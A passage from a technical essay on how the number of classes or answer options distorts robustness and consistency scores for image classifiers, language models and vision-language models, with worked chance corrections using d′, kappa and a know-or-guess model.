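These distances are short if the generator uses many numbers. A list of 100 random numbers typically has a Euclidean length of about 10, so a distance of 1 is a tenth of that length.

The limit depends on K because each class gets a smaller part of the space as K grows. A class's points are furthest from other classes when its region lies behind a flat border. With two classes, that border runs through the centre of the distribution, and many points lie far from it. With ten, each class gets a tenth of the points, and the border lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. The normal distribution's density falls quickly beyond there, so most of the region's points are close to the border. Ten such regions would overlap, so the true limit for ten classes must be lower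 still.

Lucky guesses don't affect this result, because it concerns whether a classifier's answer changes, not whether the answer is right. But the result is only an upper bound on robustness, and real classifiers may be far less robust than it allows, so a drop in the bound doesn't prove that their robustness drops too. Fawzi and colleagues note that earlier bounds suggested the opposite, that attacks are less likely to succeed when there are more classes.

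The assumptions about images are also open to doubt. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports that natural image classes are too localised to meet the conditions of a related family of proofs. Those proofs derive the existence of attacks from how the data are spread out. The paper concludes that theory alone can't settle the question, and tests networks instead.

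### One set of results on three scales

The results of the three class-number experiments are available only as curves, without the accuracies themselves. For a conversion we can use *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which gives figures for one network design on datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. Its robust accuracy is certified, which means an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly and a calculation proves that no change to the image up to a Euclidean length of 36/255 could alter the answer. Accuracy under any attack within that limit can't be lower than the certified figure.

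| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Clean accuracy | 80.4% | 54.2% | 43.6% |
| Robust accuracy | 66.3% | 37.8% | 30.0% |
| Chance-corrected robust accuracy | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Clean d′ | 2.48 | 2.61 | 2.56 |
| Robust d′ | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.18 |
| Robust accuracy if d′ stayed at 1.97 | 66% | 31% | 24% |

From 10 to 100 classes, robust accuracy falls by 28.5 points and clean accuracy by 26.2, so most of the fall in robust accuracy is present even without an attack. The accuracy drop caused by the attack is 14.1 points with 10 classes, 16.4 with 100 and 13.6 with 200.

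How much of the fall in robust accuracy remains after adjusting for the number of classes depends on the scale. Under the know-or-guess model, fewer lucky guesses would lower robust accuracy only from 66% to 63%, so about 25 points of the 28.5-point fall remain. If d′ stayed constant, robust accuracy would fall to 31%, which is lower than the network's score, so none of the fall remains. Likewise, the share of the clean score kept under attack falls from 80% to 69% after correction for guessing but rises from 79% to 83% in units of d′.

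CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that certified accuracy at the same radius rises with the amount of training data. The smaller number of images per class should therefore have put the 100-class network at a disadvantage, so it can't explain that network's higher d′.

Lookalike classes are a bigger problem for the conversion. If the CIFAR-100 network confused classes only within their groups of five, its robust d′ would be 0.64 instead of 2.16, and it would look far weaker than the CIFAR-10 network. The true value is probably between the two. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-100 networks with PGD and found that 37% to 39% of the wrong answers stayed within the right group, compared with the 4%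 expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 99 classes. These results therefore neither show nor rule out that extra classes weaken a network.

### The attacker chooses the wrong answer

An attack also changes what d′ means, because the attacker can push each image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Ma and colleagues use an attack that does this literally: it aims at one wrong class after another until one attempt succeeds or none is left. (They leave out classes from the right group, because they want to cause more serious mistakes.)

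In one special case, this freedom does not change the formula. Suppose the attack can close the gap between the true class and any wrong class by the same amount δ. An image is then still classified correctly only if the true class leads every wrong class by more than δ before the attack. If the clean evidence fits the d′ model, the usual formula gives the accuracy under attack with d′ − δ in place of d′. The drop in d′ would then measure how far the attack can close the gap, whatever the number of classes.

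Real attacks don't reach every class equally. *Almost for Free* (2026) attacks a ResNet with 1,000 ImageNet classes by passing images through a small filter, and counts how often successful attacks lead to each class. With the milder of two filters, 39.1% of successful attacks were classified as "window screen", and no other class got more than 1.6%. With the stronger filter, 20.1% were classified as "swing" and 10.4% as "mountain bike". An even spread would give each class 0.1%. The filter may add a texture that looks like a screen, so other attacks could favour other classes.

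Wrong classes aren't independent even without an attack. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, measured the angle between a ResNet-50's internal features for an image and its reference direction for each ImageNet class. A smaller angle means stronger evidence for that class. The angles averaged 66.8° for the true class and 90.0° for wrong ones, with standard deviations of 5.6° and 3.0°. If the angles for the 999 wrong classes were independent draws, the smallest would usually be about 80° and the network would be right about 99% of the time. (This ignores any differences in the lengths of the reference directions.) ResNet-50 actually gets about 76% of ImageNet right, so a few classes that resemble the true one probably cause most of its mistakes.

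An attack changes each image separately and may favour a different wrong class each time, so the d′ calculated from robust accuracy need not match the average evidence in the attacked images. Under attack, d′ is therefore a rescaled accuracy rather than a measured sensitivity. It is still useful for checking whether accuracy falls more than we would expect from the number of classes.

A researcher with access to the network could compare classifiers more fairly by attacking towards one randomly chosen wrong class at a time and measuring the share of images on which the true class still outscores it. This measure would be the counterpart of pairwise accuracy. Its chance rate is 50% for any number of classes, and adding classes doesn't give the attacker more targets. It would understate the risk in practice, though, because real attackers can choose their target.

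### The smallest change that works

Another option is to measure how large a change the attacker needs, instead of measuring accuracy. For each image, this is the distance to the nearest point at which the classifier gives another answer, and a lucky guess doesn't make it longer. Fawzi and colleagues define robustness this way, and Qian and colleagues report such distances alongside robust accuracy.

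The number of classes still matters, because the distance to an error is the distance to the nearest of the M − 1 other classes. If the scores for the existing classes stay the same, adding a class can shorten this distance or leave it unchanged, but cannot lengthen it for an image the classifier still gets right. In the d′ model with a d′ of 3, the true class's score exceeds the highest other score by an average of 3 units with two classes, 1.5 with ten and 0.5 with a hundred. Fawzi and colleagues' upper bound on the median distance also falls by almost half between two and ten classes.

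Qian and colleagues avoided this effect by testing every network on the same two-way question. Even then, fooling the ten-label network took smaller changes than fooling the two-label one.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* summarises robustness on a whole test set as the smallest distortion at which 90% of attacks succeed. A worst-case attack can reach that rate with any number of classes, but random noise can't when there are only two, equally frequent classes. For noise, a better measure is the level at which d′ falls to a fixed value, which Meyer and Bilger used with spoken words.

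Image size affects these measures too. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) attacked networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), using only images that all the networks classified correctly. But their ImageNet images are 224 pixels wide, while the CIFAR images are 32. Changing every pixel by the same amount therefore produces a change with seven times the Euclidean length on the larger images. Juraev and colleagues instead measured how much the image's structure had changed, which avoids that problem but doesn't separate the effect of image size from that of the number of classes.

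*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) tests a detector of tampered images on networks trained with 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100. It attacks the networks with the fast gradient sign method and a version that repeats it in small steps. The detector caught more than 98% of the attacked images while rejecting 1% of the untouched ones, and the number of classes made no notable difference. The detector chooses between two answers however many classes the network has, so its scores can be compared across these networks without conversion, but they don't show how easily the attacks fooled the networks.

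## Language models: answer options and consistency under rewording

Researchers often test the robustness of language models without an attacker, by rewording a question, adding typing errors, changing the layout or reordering the answer options. Some then measure how much accuracy varies between versions, and others measure how often the answer stays the same. The second measure requires no answer key, so it also works for questions of opinion. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models give the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70–85% of questions, and two to four different answers for the rest.

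Two answers can agree by accident, and this happens more often when there are few options. Suppose a model is right with probability p on every item, its answers to two versions are independent, and its errors fall evenly on the M − 1 wrong options. The two answers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²/(M − 1).

The first term is the chance that both answers are right, and the second is the chance that both are the same wrong option. If p is 0.6, the two answers agree 52% of the time with two options and 38% with ten.

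### Scores with different floors

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency as the share of prompt versions that get the most common answer. With M answer options, this share cannot fall below 1/M. For a model that picks at random, the average share also depends on the number of versions. With three versions, it is 75% for two options and 56% for four.

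In their tests of four families of models, consistency under paraphrase averaged 94% on factual questions and 89% on questions about values and politics. When they changed the order of the options, it fell to 49% and 33%. If each question has four options, 33% is lower than random picks would score, since these average 53% over four orders and about 36% over all 24 possible orders. A model that always chose the same position would score 25% if each option appeared there equally often, so the low figure suggests that models often follow the position or the letter. (It could also arise if the score compared letters without undoing the reordering.)

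On some consistency scores, a guesser looks more consistent when there are more options. *RoParQ* (2025) takes the standard deviation of accuracy over three wordings of each question, averages it over questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average, so higher scores mean more consistency. A guesser that answers each wording once scores 1.5 with two options, 1.9 with four and 3.0 with ten. With ten options, it usually gets all three wordings wrong, so its accuracy varies little.

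*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) can reduce each response to correct, incorrect or abstain before measuring consistency. The formula for the expected match rate then no longer includes the number of options, M. For example, two independent answers with 60% accuracy match 52% of the time. But two different wrong answers also count as a match.

### Six datasets in 24 settings

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues tested nine openly available models on 100 items from each of six datasets. They asked every question in all 24 combinations of two wordings, two numbers of worked examples (two or four), three noise conditions (none, replaced spaces, or random characters at both ends of the prompt) and two temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Their main measure is output consistency, the share of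 items on which all 24 answers match.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95–97% and consistency was 81–94%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness emerges once models master a task, and that it may need less separate study.

They also compare consistency with a random baseline, which assumes that the model's chance of a right answer in each setting equals its overall accuracy. On IMDB this baseline is 33–54%. These figures match 0.955²⁴ and 0.975²⁴, so the baseline appears to be p²⁴, the chance of 24 right answers in a row. This leaves out the chance of the same wrong answer 24 times, but with two options and 60% accuracy that chance is less than one in a billion. The number of options therefore hardly affects the baseline.

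The baseline's main weakness is that it assumes all items are equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 two-option items right and guesses the other ten at random, guessing again in each of 24 settings. Its accuracy is 95%, so the baseline predicts a consistency of 29%. The actual consistency is 90%, because random guesses almost never give the same answer in all 24 settings. The model beats the baseline by 61 points only because some items are easier for it than others.

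This is the know-or-guess model again. If the model guesses afresh in each setting, its consistency over many settings is simply k, its chance-corrected accuracy. Here are both predictions for the six datasets, using the average accuracy of the nine models:

| Dataset | Options | Accuracy | Predicted consistency, equally hard items | Predicted consistency, know-or-guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 96.6% | 43% | 93% |
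| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 2 | 91.8% | 13% | 84% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 76.4% | 0.2% | 69% |
| RewardBench (better of two responses) | 2 | 73.4% | 0.1% | 47% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | up to 10 | 60.9% | 0% | 56% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 45.4% | 0% | 27% |

If we apply the know-or-guess prediction to all 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy would explain about 90% of the variance in consistency, and consistency would rise by 1.2 points for each point of accuracy. The study found 92.4% and 1.05 points. We would therefore expect a strong correlation even if models had no stability beyond knowing some of the answers.

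On the two easiest datasets, the models were less consistent than the know-or-guess model predicts. Their published margins over the baseline imply an average consistency of just under 90% on IMDB and just under 80% on BoolQ. Some answers that a model usually gets right must therefore change between settings. Rewording may not be the cause, because half of the settings used a higher temperature, and a model can change its answer at random even when the prompt stays the same.

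Models can also differ much more in consistency than in accuracy. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller one on 56%. Under the know-or-guess model, a one-point difference in accuracy would produce a two-point difference in consistency. On MMLU, accuracy differed by six points and consistency by 40, where the know-or-guess model predicts eight. A user choosing between these two models would want to know about such differences, though Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treat them as secondary.

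The effect of the number of answer options on consistency depends on how many settings a researcher tries. With two settings, a know-or-guess model agrees with itself on a share k + (1 − k)/M of items, which equals its accuracy. With 24, its guesses almost never all agree, so the share falls to about k. If the two models in the running example answer altered inputs this way, the two-class model is consistent on 70% of items and the ten-class model on 55% with two settings. With 24 settings, the figures are 40% and 50%, so the order reverses.

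### Consistently wrong

A model that always picks the same option looks perfectly consistent under rewording, just as a constant classifier looks perfectly robust under attack. On a balanced two-option task, such a model's baseline would be almost zero.

ToRR, one of the benchmarks that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite in support, shows a similar pattern. It consists of ten table-reading tasks and measures robustness as one minus the average gap between a model's best and worst score on an item. One task, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables and lists no answer options, so guessing scores almost nothing. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of the 14 models on FinQA, 0.63, but its accuracy was only 4%, and a model that nearly always fails has little room to vary. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate at 47%, had a robustness of 0.59.

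Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, avoid rewarding consistent failure by counting an item only if the model gets every version right. For each five-option question in MedQA, a medical exam, they made 26 versions by shuffling options, replacing a wrong option with "none of the above", or leaving only one or two wrong options next to the right one. These are their results, with a guesser added for comparison:

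| Model | Original questions | Average, 26 versions | Average, ten versions with five options | Right in all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 69% | 62% | 18% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 75% | 67% | 31% |
| BioMistral | 38% | 58% | 43% | 11% |
| Guesser | 20% | 33% | 20% | 0% |

Most of BioMistral's apparent 20-point gain on the changed questions disappears when every version has five options. The 26 versions include eight with two options and eight with three, which raises the average chance rate from 20% to 33%. Cavalin and colleagues ran the five-option comparison for this reason.

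Counting an item as correct only if the model answers every version correctly removes lucky guesses and exposes a model that always picks the same letter. The consistency index, however, still depends on the chance rate. It is one minus the difference between the original accuracy and the share of items answered correctly in all versions. A pure guesser would get an index of 0.5 with two options, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten, because it has less accuracy to lose when there are more options. BioMistral also had less accuracy to lose than BioMedical Llama3, so its index is higher (0.73 against 0.58) even though it keeps a smaller share of its original accuracy (29% against 42%).

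### Correcting agreement for chance

We earlier used kappa to compare a classifier's answers with the true labels, but it can also be used to compare two sets of answers. Observed agreement then replaces accuracy in the formula, and the result depends on how we calculate the agreement expected by chance.

Cohen's version uses the frequency of each answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, argue that this doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because option A in one question has nothing to do with option A in the next. They compare different models and use the expected agreement

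p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(M − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. If the models report only their answers, these are their accuracies. When questions have different numbers of options, Goel and colleagues average 1/(M − 1) over the questions.

The same formula applies to one model tested with two wordings. Suppose its accuracy is 60% with each wording and its answers match on 80% of items. The expected agreement is 52% with two options, which gives a kappa of 0.58, and 38% with ten, which gives a kappa of 0.68. The same observed agreement is therefore stronger evidence of consistency when there are more options.

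This correction adjusts for accuracy and the number of options, but not for unequal difficulty. The model that tosses a coin on ten of its 100 items gives the same answer in two settings on 95% of items, against an expected 90.5%. Its kappa is 0.47, even though its coin tosses are independent. The correction also fails to detect constant answers. A model that always says "yes" on a balanced two-option task has an observed agreement of 100%, an expected agreement of 50% and a kappa of 1. With Cohen's version, the expected agreement is also 100%, so kappa is undefined and the researcher can at least see that something is wrong.

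A researcher can separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness by repeating each wording several times. If answers to the same wording differ as often as answers to different wordings, the wording isn't the cause. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer two survey questions as a described person would, ran the same prompt ten times, and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for any number of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. A researcher who tested rewordings by asking GPT-5.4-mini each version once would mistake much of this randomness for sensitivity to wording.

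### MMLU against MMLU-Pro

MMLU covers 57 subjects with four options per question. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor with up to ten options. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score generally varied by 4–5 points on MMLU (11 at most) and by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro (3.7 at most). They suggest that MMLU is less stable partly because each question has only three wrong options.

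Going from four options to ten would not by itself halve the variation. Under the know-or-guess model, a prompt that changes k by 6 points changes accuracy by 4.5 points with four options and 5.4 with ten, so scores should vary more with ten. The d′ model usually predicts more variation with ten options too. At a d′ of 1.5, a change of 0.1 in d′ changes accuracy by about 2.8 points with four options and 3.4 with ten.

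Guessing alone would make scores vary slightly less with ten options than with four. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the others afresh for each prompt. On test sets as large as these, the gap between its best and worst of 24 scores would average 1.0 point with four options and 0.75 with ten. That difference is a quarter of a point, while the observed difference is more than two points.

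Wang and colleagues changed much more than the number of options:

- They removed 5,886 of MMLU's 13,937 questions because more than four of eight small models got them right.
- They took 43% of the new test from other sources, mostly science problems.
- Experts removed unclear questions and corrected wrong answers.
- 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options, because reviewers deleted added options that turned out to be right.

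Removing unclear questions could have reduced the variation, because small prompt changes may be more likely to alter the answers to those questions. The comparison can't show which change to the benchmark mattered. Running the same 24 prompts on the MMLU-Pro questions with four options and then with ten would isolate the effect of M.

Lower scores on MMLU-Pro also account for part of the difference. Llama-3-8B gets 62.7% on MMLU and 35.4% on MMLU-Pro. For a model with these scores, variations of 4.5 and 2 points are nearly equal shares of its accuracy, at 7% and 6%. After correction for guessing, the shares are 12% and 8%, so MMLU-Pro still looks more stable, but the gap is smaller than in raw points.

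### Retention ratios for models that read images

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, studied models that answer questions about images. They applied 20 kinds of corruption to the images in eight benchmarks and divided corrupted by clean accuracy. Three of the benchmarks take free-text answers, so guessing scores close to zero. Three consist entirely or mostly of questions with options. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, corrected with a chance rate of 50% for HallusionBench and 25% for MMStar and MMMU:

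| Benchmark | Answers | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Retention ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | Yes or no | 68.4% | 64.7% | 95% | 80% |
| MMMU | Mostly four options | 52.7% | 50.1% | 95% | 91% |
| MMStar | Four options | 61.2% | 54.3% | 89% | 81% |
| InfoVQA | Free text | 81.5% | 68.1% | 83% | 83% |
| TextVQA | Free text | 92.3% | 73.0% | 79% | 79% |
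| ChartQA | Free text | 81.8% | 54.0% | 66% | 66% |

Before correction, every benchmark with answer options has a higher ratio than every benchmark without them, and the group averages are 93% and 76%. Correcting for guessing lowers the first average to 84% and puts HallusionBench and MMStar below InfoVQA, so about half of the gap between the averages comes from guessing. Much of the rest may come from the content, since reading small text in charts and documents needs a sharper image.

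The other two benchmarks, MathVision and MathVista, include questions with and without answer options, so their chance rates depend on the proportion of each. On MathVision, the model's ratio of 97% reflects a fall from 25.3% to 24.7%, a difference of two questions out of 304.

One of the 20 corruptions is a blank image, so the model must answer from the question alone. Accuracy without an image is a better zero point than 1/M, because a model can often tell from the question which answer is likely. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) removed the images from several benchmarks. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, six of seven models scored 50–51%, about what is expected from guessing on yes/no questions. On A-OKVQA, which offers four options, the models scored between 38% and 51%, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

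The retention ratio, which is accuracy under noise divided by clean accuracy, depends heavily on the baseline subtracted from both accuracies. Heavy noise lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B on A-OKVQA from 90% to 73%, a ratio of 81%. The ratio falls to 74% after subtracting the 25% chance rate, and to 56% after subtracting the 51% that the model scores without an image. On POPE, accuracy fell from 96% to 60%, and subtracting the 50% chance rate lowers the ratio from 63% to 22%.

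Sun and colleagues mainly studied whether models trained for long reasoning are as robust as the models they were built from. They found very similar retention ratios across benchmarks, with average correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 in two families of models. Chance rates contribute to this similarity because they raise every model's ratio on yes/no benchmarks but not on free-text ones. Correcting for chance can also widen the gap between individual models. On HallusionBench, the reasoning model R1-Onevision has a ratio of 91% and the model it was built from has 95%, but the corrected ratios are 64% and 80%. The difference between the corrected ratios is uncertain because the benchmark has 951 questions and the accuracies are close to chance.

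The comparison of individual questions is better evidence. Among questions that both models answered correctly on clean images, either both stayed correct or both became wrong on the corrupted images in 91% of cases. If each model kept about 85% of its right answers and the models failed independently, this would happen in about 75% of cases. The kappa is then about 0.65, so the models tend to fail on the same images.

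Sun and colleagues also built Distract-Bench, 506 questions whose images contain an added detail that is true but irrelevant. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 92% of its accuracy on these questions, while five reasoning models built on it kept 84–90%. All the models answered the same questions, so they share one chance rate, although the mix of formats makes its value uncertain. Subtracting any chance rate up to 50% from the accuracies lowers all these percentages but leaves Qwen2.5-VL-7B ahead.
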